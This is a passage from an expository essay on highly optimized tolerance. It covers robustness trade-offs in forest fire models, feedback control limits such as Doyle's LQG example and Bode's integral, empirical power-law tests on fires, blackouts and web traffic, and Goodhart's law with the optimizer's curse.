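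They also conjectured, but did not test, that a risk-averse forest would cope better with design flaws and with changes in the sparks. They reasoned that its largest stands are smaller, so a gap that joins two of them creates a smaller fire. A simple argument supports the conjecture for changes in spark frequency. The expected loss is an average of the possible losses, so it can never exceed the largest of them. Limiting the largest loss therefore protects against any error about how often known disturbances occur, as the last column of the table shows. Designs that protect against a chosen set of distributions apply the same idea less drastically. The argument does not extend to flaws, which change the losses themselves, or to disturbances missing from the model.

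Making a structure less sensitive to flaws can reduce its average strength. Liu, Xiao and Cirak (2025), in *Bayesian buckling load optimisation for structures with geometric uncertainties*, optimized a star-shaped dome of bars with small random errors in its geometry. One design had the highest possible average buckling load. For the other, which used the same volume of material, they also tried to reduce the load's standard deviation, which measures how much the load varies between imperfect copies of the dome. The second design's standard deviation was 49 percent of the first's, but its average load was 65 percent of the first's.

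A dome design can vary less in strength and still have weaker worst-case copies. Suppose the standard deviation of the first design were 20 percent of its average load. A copy two standard deviations below average would still carry 60 percent of that load, while the corresponding copy of the second design would carry only 45 percent. Reducing variation is worthwhile only if it makes the weakest copies stronger. Penalizing the standard deviation does not guarantee this, because it also penalizes unusually strong copies. Ferrari and Sigmund take the more direct approach of limiting how the load may change just after buckling begins, which rules out designs that give way abruptly. They report that this makes the optimized structures less sensitive to imperfections.

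### Why designers may still accept the risk

Maximizing an average can be ruinous even for someone who knows all the odds. A gambler who stakes everything on each favorable bet has the highest expected winnings but is practically certain to go broke. Newman and colleagues use gambler's ruin to argue that it is sensible to accept a slightly lower return in order to survive. They expect people who dislike risk to prefer COLD designs, though the people who choose a design do not always bear its losses.

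Limited liability is one reason. A company's owners can usually lose no more than they invested, so any damage beyond that amount costs them nothing. If the owners of the three-hazard system can lose at most 10, their own expected loss under the optimized design is 0.79. They can reduce it to 0.67 by leaving the rarest hazard unprotected and dividing its resources between the other two. Customers, neighbors or taxpayers bear the rest of the damage. Such owners do worse for society than a risk-neutral designer would, even if each of them personally dislikes risk. Regulators and lenders can counteract this incentive, for example by requiring insurance.

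Competition over short periods can have a similar effect. In *Mutation, specialization, and hypersensitivity in highly optimized tolerance*, Zhou, Carlson and Doyle (2002) let small forests compete in a model of evolution. They started with 1,000 random 16-by-16 grids, on which sparks were common in one corner and rare in the opposite one. In each generation, every grid had two offspring, and on average one site on one of them changed from tree to empty or back. Grids with a yield below 0.4 were removed, and the fittest of the rest filled the 1,000 places.

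Zhou and colleagues reserved 50 places for each of two types of grid so that neither could disappear. The fitness of a "tortoise" was its average yield over all possible sparks, while that of a "hare" was its yield after a single spark, drawn anew each generation. Both types evolved compact stands behind clear firebreaks, but the tortoises kept a firebreak near the corner where sparks were rare, while the hares lost theirs and grew trees there.

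For long periods the hares held nearly all the open places. Then a spark landed in the quiet corner, burned most of each hare's trees and killed almost all the hares outside the reserve. The tortoises survived and multiplied, but once the grids had filled all the places again, the hares soon drove them back to their 50 reserved places. In runs without reserved places, one type took over within about 10 generations, mostly by luck. If the tortoises won, they lasted indefinitely, but if the hares won, they eventually evolved until one rare spark killed them all.

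The tortoises were not cautious in Newman and colleagues' sense, since they maximized average yield, as a risk-neutral forester does. They still lost most of the time, because a firebreak in the quiet corner takes the place of a few trees in every generation and helps only when a rare spark lands there. The hares, which met no such spark in most generations, had an even heavier tail of losses than the tortoises. Their fragility came from a disturbance model based on too little experience. Risk aversion could not have corrected it, because risk aversion only gives more weight to losses that are already in the designer's calculation.

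Zhou and colleagues call their model a severe abstraction of biology, but they think it could equally describe competition between companies or technologies. They add that an engineer might also deliberately risk disaster for better short-term performance. In a variant without reserved places, some grids evolved where sparks were uniform. These grids became generalists with evenly spaced firebreaks, which almost never suffered large extinctions but yielded less than specialists where sparks were uneven. When a rare spark wiped out the specialists, generalists moved into the empty habitat, flourished, and over the following generations evolved into specialists themselves.

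## Is some fragility unavoidable in any controlled system?

The forest is weak evidence that fragility is inevitable, because a cautious forester can prevent the largest fires for a small loss of yield. Systems that respond to disturbances as they happen, such as autopilots and living cells, are better evidence. For many of them, a theorem Hendrik Bode published in 1945 sets a hard limit on what any controller can achieve.

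### Feedback, gain and stability margin

*Feedback* means measuring what a system does and using the measurement to adjust it. Suppose that once a minute a thermostat measures how far a room is from its target temperature, then shifts the temperature in the opposite direction by that error times a number called the *gain*. With a gain of 0.5, the error halves every minute, and with a gain of 1 it disappears after one minute. With a gain of 2.5, an error of 1 degree becomes −1.5, then 2.25, then −3.4. The loop is unstable, and the thermostat itself causes the swings.

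The errors start to grow once the gain exceeds 2. If a designer chooses a gain of 1, the real heater can therefore be up to twice as strong as the one in her model. This room for error is the *stability margin*, which is how far a controlled system can depart from its model before it becomes unstable. Engineers usually measure it with the gain margin, the factor by which the strength of the response can differ from the model, and the phase margin, the extra delay the loop can tolerate, expressed as an angle with 360 degrees for a full cycle.

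Åström (2020) writes in *Feedback Fundamentals* that feedback reduces the effects of disturbances and makes good systems from bad components, but that it may also cause instability and feeds measurement noise into the system.

### An optimal controller with almost no margin

Linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control is a method for calculating the best controller for a given model. It assumes that the system responds in proportion to its inputs, that penalties rise with the square of deviations and of control effort, and that disturbances and measurement errors follow bell curves. The controller consists of an estimator, which infers the system's state from noisy measurements, and a regulator, which acts on that estimate.

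A regulator that can measure the whole state needs no estimator and has a guaranteed stability margin. The loop stays stable even if the gain falls by half or rises by any amount. In 1978 Doyle showed with one small example that the full LQG controller, which includes an estimator, has no guaranteed margin.

His example has two quantities that both grow exponentially if left alone. The controller can push only the second, which drives the first, and can measure only the first. The designer chooses *q*, the weight of deviations relative to control effort, and assumes a value for σ, the strength of the disturbances relative to the measurement noise. These determine how strongly the optimal regulator acts on its estimates (*f*) and how strongly the estimator reacts to new measurements (*d*):

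*f* = 2 + √(4 + *q*), *d* = 2 + √(4 + σ)

Let *m* be the real strength of the controller's push divided by its strength in the model, so *m* is 1 if the model is right. The loop can be stable only if both of these conditions hold:

*d* + *f* − 4 + 2(*m* − 1) · *d* · *f* > 0

1 + (1 − *m*) · *d* · *f* > 0

The lower condition fails once *m* reaches 1 + 1/(*d* · *f*). If *q* and σ are both 1, *d* and *f* are both 4.24 and their product is 17.9, so the loop becomes unstable when the push is about 5.6 percent stronger than in the model. If *q* and σ are both 100, the product is 149 and the limit is about 0.7 percent. Doyle could make the margin as small as he liked by choosing large enough values of *q* and σ.

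The upper condition concerns a push that is too weak. With *q* and σ at 1, it fails when the push is 12.5 percent weaker than in the model. But the two conditions are necessary but not sufficient for stability, and a full calculation shows that the loop is already unstable when the push is about 8 percent weaker. A regulator that measured both quantities would keep the same system stable with any push above 47 percent of the modeled strength.

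The margin shrinks when the designer penalizes deviations more heavily or expects stronger disturbances. Doyle remarked that engineers had often made these changes believing they would make a controller less sensitive. Both changes make the controller react faster, which makes it depend more on the accuracy of its model.

In *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Venkataraman and Seiler (2018) tested whether a controller found by trial and improvement would have the same weakness. They used a version of Doyle's example with *q* and σ at 1,000, for which the LQG controller tolerates a gain only 0.07 percent too high. Their search started from 30,000 random settings and improved each one step by step, without using the LQG solution. The best controller had an LQG objective value 8.3 percent above the optimum and tolerated a gain 1.1 percent too high. This margin was still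 tiny because the search used the same objective, which doesn't account for errors in the model.

Doyle's result shows that optimality doesn't guarantee adequate margins, but many LQG controllers have them. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) derives bounds on the model error that a particular LQG design can tolerate. The thin margin in Doyle's example is also avoidable. A standard industrial controller, which responds to the error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change, can keep the same system stable at any gain above a third of the nominal one. It performs worse on average under the model, so here too the designer can trade nominal performance for robustness, as robust control methods do.

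### Bode's integral

Bode's theorem applies to all controllers, good or bad, and concerns the frequencies of disturbances, or how quickly they rise and fall. If the weather alone would keep the room a steady 1 degree too warm, the thermostat with a gain of 1 removes the error completely. But if the weather alone would make the room 1 degree too warm and 1 degree too cold in alternate minutes, each correction arrives just as the error has changed sign, so the room ends up 2 degrees off instead of 1.

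Engineers describe this with the *sensitivity* |*S*(ω)|, the size of a disturbance's effect with feedback divided by its size without feedback, at frequency ω. A sensitivity of 0.1 means that feedback removes nine tenths of the effect, and a sensitivity of 2 means that it doubles the effect. Bode's integral formula is

∫ ln |*S*(ω)| dω = 0

where the integral runs over all frequencies from zero to infinity. The logarithm is negative where feedback suppresses disturbances and positive where it amplifies them, so the two areas must cancel. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, since pushing the surface down in one place raises it elsewhere. Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019), in *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints*, give the conditions. The loop must be linear, its properties must not change over time, and its response must fall off fast enough at high frequencies. The system and its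 controller must also be stable on their own.

Suppose a controller reduces disturbances tenfold over a band of frequencies 1 unit wide. This gives an area of −ln 10, or −2.30, which amplification elsewhere must balance. If the designer spreads the amplification evenly over 10 units, the logarithm there is 0.23 and disturbances grow by a factor of 1.26. If only 2 units are available, the factor is 3.16.

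In theory, a designer could make the amplification negligible by spreading it over an enormous band of frequencies, but the loop would have to respond very precisely over the whole band. Gunter Stein, an engineer at Honeywell, explained why this fails in practice in his December 1989 lecture *Respect the Unstable*. In the printed version, Stein (2003) compares the control engineer to a ditch digger who can move dirt but never get rid of it. Real sensors, motors and structures follow their models only up to some frequency, which Stein calls the available bandwidth, and nearly all of the amplification has to fit below it.

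*Feedback control of vortex shedding using data-driven modelling* (2026) compares controllers for swirling flow based on models of increasing detail. Controllers based on the more detailed models also acted to suppress faster instabilities. This amplified disturbances over a broad range of other frequencies and made the controllers increasingly unstable. The chosen model captured 77 percent of the system's energy.

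Amplification also reduces the stability margin. The reciprocal of the peak sensitivity measures the loop's distance from instability, so a peak of 2 leaves half the distance that a peak of 1 would.

### Unstable aircraft

If a system is unstable on its own, the amplification must exceed the suppression. The integral then equals π times the sum of the growth rates of the unstable motions, instead of zero. A stick balanced on a hand is an example. Shorter sticks fall faster, with a growth rate of √(*g*/*L*), where *g* is the acceleration of gravity and *L* is the stick's length. Stein estimates that a person can respond accurately up to about 2 cycles per second. Even if the person spreads the amplification evenly over that range, the sensitivity is about 2.2 for a 1-meter stick and 4.8 for a 25-centimeter one. At these sensitivities, small imperfections in the person's movements are enough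 to make the stick fall.

The X-29, a research aircraft with forward-swept wings, posed the same problem. Its lift acted ahead of its center of gravity, so when the nose pitched up, the lift increased and pushed it up further. The designers accepted this because a stable aircraft needs a tail that pushes down against the lift, which adds weight and reduces efficiency. They wanted slight instability at supersonic speeds, but this meant severe instability at lower speeds, where a deviation could double in about 0.12 seconds. According to the foreword of NASA's *Sweeping Forward* (2015), technical experts had written letters warning against flying it.

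Stein's analysis needs only three numbers, all in radians per second. The unstable growth rate *p* was 6, the available bandwidth Ω*a* was 40, and the designers wanted good performance up to a frequency Ω1 of 3. He assumed a sensitivity that rises up to Ω1 and then stays level until Ω*a*. Bode's integral then gives the lowest possible peak for that shape:

peak = exp[(π · *p* + Ω1) / Ω*a*]

The resulting peak is about 1.73, which Stein gives as roughly 1.75. If the aircraft had been stable, with *p* at zero, the peak would have been only 1.08, so nearly all of the amplification came from the instability. A controller of this kind had a phase margin of at most 35 degrees, but military specifications required 45. Several design teams had argued for years about why none of them could meet the specification. The aircraft eventually flew under a special exemption and completed 374 test flights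 without an accident.

The Swedish Gripen fighter was about half as unstable as the X-29, but a prototype crashed in 1989 and another Gripen crashed in 1993 for similar reasons. Once its control surfaces were moving at their maximum speed, they could no longer keep up with the aircraft's motion. Bode's integral assumes that the response stays proportional to the error, so it does not account for this limit. Stein points out that feedback can stabilize an unstable system only against disturbances up to a certain size, because every real controller has limited strength and speed.

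NASA has since returned to Stein's analysis for the X-59, an aircraft whose long, thin body makes its sonic boom quieter. Grauer, in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, first checked the X-29 figures against detailed models. The bandwidth of 40 was right, but Stein had attributed it to airframe bending and the speed of the flight computer. Grauer traced it mainly to the actuators that move the control surfaces and a part of the control law that compensates for their delay. That compensation raised the effective bandwidth from about 25 to 40. The available bandwidth therefore depends partly on the controller, so Stein was wrong to treat it as fixed by the hardware.

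The X-59 is about half as unstable as the X-29, with a growth rate of at most 3.1, but its body also begins to bend at about half the frequency, so it is not much easier to control. Stein's formula, with a bandwidth estimated from the hardware, underestimated the peaks in most of the flight conditions Grauer examined. The gain and phase margins, calculated directly, were adequate. Grauer concludes that Stein's method gives useful insight but is too imprecise for design.

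### Oscillations in yeast

Living cells face a similar limit when they break down sugar for energy. This process, glycolysis, produces ATP, the molecule that powers most of the cell's work, but its first steps also consume ATP. If ATP runs low, the cell has less available to make more. Biologists have known since the 1960s that levels of the chemicals involved can oscillate in yeast, and they have debated what purpose the oscillations might serve. Chandra, Buzi and Doyle (2011), in *Glycolytic Oscillations and Limits on Robust Efficiency*, argue that the oscillations are a side effect of a trade-off between efficiency and robustness and have no purpose.

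In their model, ATP slows down an early enzyme in the chain, so production rises when ATP falls. Let *h* be the strength of this feedback and *k* the speed of the later reactions, which depends on how much enzyme the cell makes. With the other parameters at simple values, the percentage drop in ATP equals the percentage rise in demand divided by *h* − 1, and the system is stable only if *h* is between 1 and 1 + *k*. If *k* and *h* are both 3, a 10 percent rise in demand lowers ATP by 5 percent. Stronger feedback would reduce this drop, but only to about 3.3 percent as *h* approaches 4, where the system begins to oscillate.

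The cell can move this limit by making more enzyme, which uses energy and materials, or by using a more complex enzyme later in the chain that also responds to ATP. In the example, feedback of strength 1 on that later enzyme raises the limit on *h* from 4 to 6, which reduces the smallest possible drop from 3.3 to 2 percent. Real cells have this additional feedback, which most earlier models left out.

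These formulas are specific to the model, so Chandra and colleagues also used Bode's integral to derive limits for any linear controller acting on the early enzyme, however complex. If the cell suppresses disturbances at some frequencies, it must amplify them at others, and because the process consumes its own product, most of that amplification has to occur below a certain frequency. That frequency falls as the later reactions slow down, which leaves a narrower range for the amplification.

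The experimental results are consistent with the theory but test it only loosely. Chandra and colleagues grew yeast in ethanol, which lowers the amount of the later enzymes, starved it briefly, and switched it to sugar without oxygen. Some of these cells fluctuated before settling down, while cells grown in sugar did not. No single cell kept oscillating under any condition. Researchers have seen sustained oscillations only in dense suspensions of yeast and in extracts from broken cells. Healthy single cells apparently stay away from the limit, which requires additional enzyme and regulation.

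### What is conserved

For the loops it covers, Bode's integral is a conservation law for the total logarithm of sensitivity across frequencies, but damage also depends on which frequencies the disturbances occupy. Suppose that disturbances have a power of 100 in a frequency band 1 unit wide and a power of 1 in each of the next 10 units, for a total of 110. A controller that reduces their amplitude tenfold in the first band and increases it by a factor of 1.26 in the others lowers the total power to about 17, because power is proportional to the square of amplitude. If the strong disturbances then move into one of the other 10 units, the disturbance model behind the design is wrong, and the total rises to about 173, compared with 110 without feedback.

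The law also has exceptions. Emami-Naeini and de Roover give an example in which suppression exceeds amplification because the loop's response falls off slowly at high frequencies. *The Waterbed Effect on Quasiperiodic Disturbance Observer* (Muramatsu, 2025) analyzes a controller for disturbances that nearly repeat, such as vibrations from a rotating machine. The controller stores the last cycle to predict the next one, and with suitable settings it suppresses the repeating disturbance without amplifying any others. *Shaping Nonlinearity in Reset Controllers for Precision Motion Systems* (Karbasizadeh and HosseinNia, 2022) explains that demand for speed and accuracy has pushed linear controllers to their limits, so engineers who build precision machines have also turned to nonlinear ones.

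Some limits remain even for nonlinear and learned controllers. *Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (Fang and Zhu, 2020) derives a bound for any controller without information about the future. If the part of a disturbance that cannot be predicted from its past follows a bell curve with standard deviation *s*, the error left after correction has a typical size of at least *s*. If the system has an unstable motion that grows by 10 percent per step, the minimum rises to 1.1 times *s*. This bound does not imply that every improvement causes an equal deterioration elsewhere.

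Neither result establishes a "conservation of fragility" for companies, hospitals or governments, where the idea is only an analogy. Bode's integral applies to a linear loop with a defined input and output, and balances lower sensitivity at some frequencies against higher sensitivity at others. An institution's rules change, its staff respond differently to large and small problems, and many of its failures involve no feedback loop. A manager who reacts strongly to late information can make fluctuations worse, as the thermostat does, but the theorem does not show that each gain in efficiency must create an equal weakness.

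Even where the law holds exactly, designers can reduce the amplification by changing the system. In Stein's formula, doubling the X-29's available bandwidth with better sensors, computers and actuators would lower the peak from 1.73 to 1.31. Halving the growth rate of its instability would lower the peak to 1.36, but the aircraft would lose some of the aerodynamic efficiency that its designers gained by making it unstable.

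## Do real systems behave as the theory says?

The probability-loss-resource model predicts that large losses follow a power law with a tail exponent of 1/*d*, which is 1/2 for fires that spread over land and 1 for a document split into web pages. Doyle and Carlson reported "excellent agreement" with data on both. Later work confirmed the match for fires, but also showed that such a match is weak evidence of what caused it.

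### Wildfires

The most detailed test is by Moritz, Morais and colleagues (2005), in *Wildfires, complexity, and highly optimized tolerance*. They reanalyzed four catalogs of fires: 4,284 on United States wildlife refuges and similar land, 298 in the Australian Capital Territory, 164 in Alaskan forests, and 120 very large fires in the western United States that researchers had dated from tree rings. They compared each catalog with the formula

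P(size ≥ *l*) = *A* · [(*C* + *l*)^(−1/2) − (*C* + *L*)^(−1/2)]

The power law breaks down below size *C*, for example because small fires go unrecorded, and above size *L*, for example because the land is limited. *A* only adjusts for the number of fires. The exponent of 1/2 comes from the theory and was not fitted to the data.

The formula fitted all four catalogs closely, although the landscapes had little in common. The standard forest model of self-organized criticality fitted them much less closely. Its exponent is about 0.15, so fires ten times as large would be only 1.4 times rarer.

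Moritz and colleagues added a fifth catalog, of about 800 fires in Los Padres National Forest in California between 1911 and 1995. The median fire burned 0.8 square kilometers, but the 15 largest burned half the total area. The same formula fitted these fires.

They simulated 500 years of fires in the nearby Santa Monica Mountains to find out what might produce the pattern. Their program, HFire, calculates how fire spreads from cell to cell, given the slope, vegetation and weather, and lets plants regrow. With realistic settings, the simulated fires matched both the Los Padres record and the formula, except that the two largest Los Padres fires were too big to fit in the smaller simulated area.

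Moritz and colleagues took this as support for the theory, but it also gives reason for doubt. HFire does not optimize anything, and it starts fires with equal probability everywhere. In Carlson and Doyle's model, evenly distributed sparks produce equal stands and fires of a single size, so the range of sizes in HFire must have another source, such as differences in weather and vegetation. Moritz and colleagues suggest that the optimization may be hidden in the vegetation map, since plants have adapted to local fires over a very long time. But they acknowledge that they know of no selection process that acts on whole ecosystems, and that a wild landscape has no clear counterpart to the designer's resources. They conclude that their findings do not prove the theory describes the real mechanism.

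### An exponent of one half or three halves?

The match also depends on the version of the theory. The continuous forest model of Newman and colleagues has a tail exponent of 3/2 in two dimensions, which they noted is far from the 1/2 measured in real forests. In the Los Padres record, about 400 fires were larger than the median of 0.8 square kilometers. If sizes above the median followed a power law with an exponent of 3/2, fewer than one of these fires would be expected to reach 80 square kilometers. The 15 largest burned an average of 330 square kilometers.

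Manning and colleagues replied that the two exponents arise under different conditions. In their cuts model, a strip with thin firebreaks, the higher exponent appears where resources are dense and the lower one where they are sparse. Records of fires, power cuts and downloads mostly cover large events, which occur where resources are sparse, so they should show the lower exponent. Manning and colleagues knew of no clear example of the higher exponent in real data. They suggested that small events are rarely monitored, and that people with plenty of resources may not bother to optimize.

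This explains how one theory can give both exponents, but it does not show that real forests are in the sparse condition. Manning and colleagues solved the cuts model only in one dimension, where the exponents are 2 and 1, so applying the result to forests is an extrapolation. The higher exponent also depends on how the sparks are distributed. If the chance of a spark beyond a distance *x* falls as *x*^(−*a*), the exponent for small fires is 2*a*/(*a* + 1), which is 4/3 when *a* is 2 and approaches 1 as *a* approaches 1. The theory can therefore be made to fit many results after the fact.

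One distinctive prediction of the cuts model is that, within a single system, the power law should be steep for small events and shallower for large ones. The curves that fit the fire catalogs bend the other way, from shallow to steep. Unrecorded small fires and limited land could cause these bends whatever the mechanism, so the catalogs neither support nor refute the prediction.

### Blackouts, web traffic and stricter tests

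Stubna and Fowler (2003) applied the theory to blackouts in *An Application of the Highly Optimized Tolerance Model to Electrical Blackouts*, and Manning and colleagues count blackouts, fires and web traffic among the successes of the probability-loss-resource model. Much of the evidence from this period consisted of curves on logarithmic axes, where a power law appears as a straight line, but other distributions can look almost straight too.

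Clauset, Shalizi and Newman use a stricter method in *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007). They first estimate where the power law begins and its exponent. Then they generate many artificial data sets from the fitted power law and count how many fit it worse than the real data do. If fewer than one in ten do, they reject the power law. Finally, they check whether another distribution fits better. Their results for the three kinds of data relevant here are below, with exponents converted to tail exponents.

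| Data | Events | Events in the fitted tail | Tail exponent | Share of artificial data sets with a worse fit | Theory's 1/*d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fires on US federal land, 1986–1996 | 203,785 | 521 | 1.2 ± 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| US blackouts, by customers affected, 1984–2002 | 211 | 59 | 1.3 ± 0.3 | 0.62 | 1 or 0.5 |
| Web requests at a laboratory, one day in 1996 | 226,386 | 6,794 | 1.48 ± 0.05 | 0.00 | 1 |

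For fires, Clauset and colleagues reject a pure power law but find that one with a cutoff at large sizes fits clearly better. The formula that Moritz and colleagues used has such a cutoff, so this test does not rule it out. The higher exponent need not contradict theirs, because it describes only the largest fires, where the formula's curve bends downward. With the Los Padres values, the formula's local exponent rises from about 0.5 at 5 square kilometers to 0.7 at 100 and 1.1 at 300.

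The blackout data are consistent with the theory but are little help in choosing between theories. An exponent of 1.3 ± 0.3 is compatible with both 1, the prediction for one dimension and sparse resources, and 1.5, the prediction for two dimensions and dense resources. It is not obvious which dimension a network of power lines has. With only 59 blackouts in the tail, Clauset and colleagues could not rule out an exponential distribution, which does not have a heavy tail.

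A power law fits web requests poorly, though none of the alternatives tested fits better. The measured exponent is well above 1. A defender of the theory could match it by setting *d* to 0.68, arguing that *d* need not be a whole number. But this would test the theory only if someone determined *d* independently, by measuring how waiting times respond to the way a site is divided.

Clauset and colleagues examined 24 data sets that researchers had thought might follow power laws, and 17 passed the first test. They found the power law truly convincing in only one, the frequencies of words in *Moby Dick*. For all but the web requests, they could not rule out a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the sizes follow a bell curve. The review *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* adds that even advanced methods need large data sets spanning several orders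 of magnitude to identify the best model. The stricter method also has problems. *Automatic Threshold Selection Leaves Finite-Degree Bias in Network Power-Law Fits* (2026) concerns a bias that arises when a program chooses where the power law begins.

These results matter more for claims about exact exponents than for the claim that optimized systems have heavy-tailed losses. Someone planning for large fires or blackouts mainly needs to know that the tail is heavy. But more theories predict a heavy tail than predict a particular exponent, so finding a heavy tail is weaker evidence for highly optimized tolerance.

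### Other ways to get a heavy tail

Chance differences in how long fires last can produce the measured exponent without any optimization. Suppose a fire doubles in area every hour and has a 71 percent chance of surviving each hour. It has a 0.71 × 0.71, or about one half, chance of lasting two more hours and quadrupling in area. Fires at least four times as large are therefore half as common, which is a power law with an exponent of 1/2. In this example there are no firebreaks and all fires start in the same conditions, so the large fires are the ones that happened to last longer.

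*Dynamic Resource Allocation in Disaster Response*, which Carlson co-wrote, uses a more realistic model in which fire spreads by a simple random process. It also reproduces the heavy tail of real fire sizes. *The Random Domino Automaton on the Bethe Lattice and Power-Law Cluster-Size Distributions* notes that a standard model of self-organized criticality, though oversimplified, reproduces some properties of real wildfires well. A heavy tail is therefore expected under the theory, but also under several of its rivals.

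### Fragile steps in the cell cycle

In *A Test of Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Nayak, Salim and colleagues (2008) tested the theory in biology without relying on power laws. Before a cell divides, it passes through checkpoints that stop the process if conditions are wrong or its DNA is damaged. They asked whether this control system is robust to most changes but fragile to a few. If so, they reasoned, the fragile steps should often be involved in cancer, and drugs that act on them should be effective.

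One study randomly varied the rates and other parameters in three published models of the cell cycle, in most runs by up to a factor of ten. For each of several hundred variations, it calculated how strongly a small change in each parameter would affect the concentrations of all the proteins. It then ranked the steps by average sensitivity. The rankings were much the same with other numerical methods or ranges of variation.

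In the model of the DNA damage checkpoint, 13 of 40 steps accounted for 95 percent of the total sensitivity. Sensitivity was spread more widely in the other two models, where it took 29 of 44 steps and 57 of 74 steps to reach the same share. Several of the most sensitive steps involved the proteins CDC25 and cyclin E, and drug developers were working on both. Flavopiridol, which blocks a group of enzymes that includes cyclin E's partner CDK2, was in 52 active early-stage trials.

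Nayak and colleagues concluded that the cell cycle is a HOT system, but they called their comparison with the literature "anecdotal" and reported evidence against it. Mice without CDK2 are born healthy, perhaps because other proteins can take over its role. A drug in an early trial may also turn out not to work. Nayak and colleagues did not count the trials that targeted steps they ranked as robust, so it is unclear whether the fragile steps were targeted more often than expected by chance. Even a clear match would show only that some steps matter more than others, which is also true of many systems that were never optimized.

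### What would distinguish the theory from its rivals?

A system's structure would provide better evidence. The probability-loss-resource model predicts how much less protection a rarer hazard should receive and how much more damage it should do. A utility or fire service with good records could check both predictions. In the doubling-fire example, by contrast, rare causes do no more damage on average than common ones.

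Greater damage from rare hazards is not enough to confirm the theory, because rare hazards may also be more violent. In southern California, the largest fires tend to occur during the Santa Ana winds, which are hot, very dry and fast. These fires might be large because protection is designed for ordinary days, as the theory says, or because no affordable protection would stop them. To tell which, researchers would have to estimate how much loss additional protection would prevent. In an optimized system, a little more spending on protection should reduce the expected loss by the same amount whichever hazard it goes to.

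Another test would be to shuffle the locations of a landscape's vegetation while keeping the same amount of each kind. If the distribution of fire sizes hardly changed, the arrangement could not be what protects the landscape. Moritz and colleagues instead added a highly flammable foreign grass to HFire, and it spread after each fire until most fires burned nearly the whole landscape. This resembles the hypersensitivity that the theory predicts, but it is weaker evidence because flammable grass would make fires larger in a random landscape too.

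### Two recent failures

On April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power almost completely. An expert panel of ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, described the sequence in its factual report of October 2025. Voltage rose in southern Spain, and power plants there disconnected, several of them because protective devices had detected excessive voltage. The grid thereby lost plants that had been helping to hold the voltage down, so it rose further and more plants disconnected. Many wind and solar plants were operating in a mode that did not adjust to the voltage. Emergency systems then cut off customers, which is the right response to a shortage of generation but tends to raise the voltage.

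The Iberian blackout mainly illustrates fragility to a disturbance that the grid's emergency defenses did not cover. Engineers knew that high voltage was dangerous, and individual plants had devices to guard against it, but those devices protected the plants' equipment in a way that harmed the grid. Optimization is not needed to explain this gap, because rules written when wind and solar plants supplied much less of the power could have left the same one.

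On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out new detection rules for Falcon, a program that runs in the core of Windows so that it can stop attacks early. According to the company's root cause analysis of August 2024, one rule made Falcon check a 21st input when its code supplied only 20. Earlier rules had accepted any value for that input, so the error had gone unnoticed. Falcon read memory it should not have, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had crashed, and staff had to repair many of them by hand.

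This was a flaw in the protection, like a gap in a firebreak or the software error that both of Ariane 5's computers shared. Sending rules to every customer at once protects them quickly against a new attack but also exposes them all to the same mistake. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases, which delay protection for some customers but let the company stop a faulty update before it reaches the rest.

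Neither case confirms the theory, because people choose such cases after the failure. Investigators of almost any large failure will find a place where protection was missing or flawed, whether or not anyone had optimized the system. A real test would rank comparable grids or software companies by how closely they had tuned their protection to expected disturbances, then record the losses of all of them over the following years, including those that never made the news.

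## Is optimizing against a model of disturbances a form of Goodhart's law?

Part of the fragility of optimized systems fits Goodhart's law, but the heavy tail of their losses does not. Under this law, a measure stops tracking its goal once someone optimizes it. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone tries to use them for control. A designer wants low losses in the world, but she cannot minimize future losses directly. She instead minimizes a proxy, the expected loss under her disturbance model, and relies on the real losses to fall with it.

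### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses the term "Goodhart effect" for cases where optimization causes the statistical relationship between a proxy and a goal to collapse, and distinguishes four variants.

In the regressional variant, the proxy is the goal plus random error. Suppose a utility compares possible sites for a substation by how many times each flooded in the last 20 years. The site with the fewest floods is probably safer than most, but it has probably also been lucky, so it will flood more often than its record suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable because every inexact measure has it.

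The extremal variant occurs when optimization pushes a system into conditions in which the proxy no longer works. A grid operator may have long records of how often a line fault spreads when the lines run at half capacity. If the operator relies on those records to run the lines almost full, each fault shifts power onto lines with no room for it, and the old rates no longer apply. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds their design limit, so the relation between measured wind and damage changes for the worst storms.

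In the causal variant, a designer can change the disturbances by acting on her model of them. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a planner who places windmills according to a model of local wind speeds, but enough windmills will change those speeds. Levees can have a similar effect. If a town bases their height on past floods, the finished levees keep the river off its old flood plain, so the same rainfall produces higher water. This violates the probability-loss-resource model's assumption that the probabilities do not depend on the design.

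The adversarial variant involves other people with their own goals. A company that guards its warehouses in proportion to past break-ins gives thieves a reason to try the ones it guards least. Incentives can also backfire. In a story that may be a legend, a reward for dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed them. A fire service that paid its crews for every small fire they put out would similarly risk encouraging them to start fires.

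### The optimizer's curse

The regressional variant is simple to calculate. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) studied a decision maker who estimates the value of several alternatives and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, the estimate for the chosen alternative is usually too high.

Suppose that a designer compares *n* designs that are in truth equally good, and that her estimates have independent errors following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The design that looks best is the one with the largest error in its favor. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, derives the average size of that error:

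*n* · ∫ *v* · *F*(*v*)^(*n*−1) · *f*(*v*) d*v*

Here *f* is the bell curve and *F*(*v*) is the chance that a single error is below *v*. The result is 1.54 standard deviations for 10 designs, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. Searching more designs therefore finds one with a larger error, even when no design is actually better than the others.

The general proof of the curse doesn't assume bell curves or equally good designs. Compared with the truly best design, the chosen design has an estimate at least as high and is at most as good in reality, so its estimate is too high by at least as much as the best design's estimate. The error in the best design's estimate is zero on average, because that design wasn't selected using the estimates.

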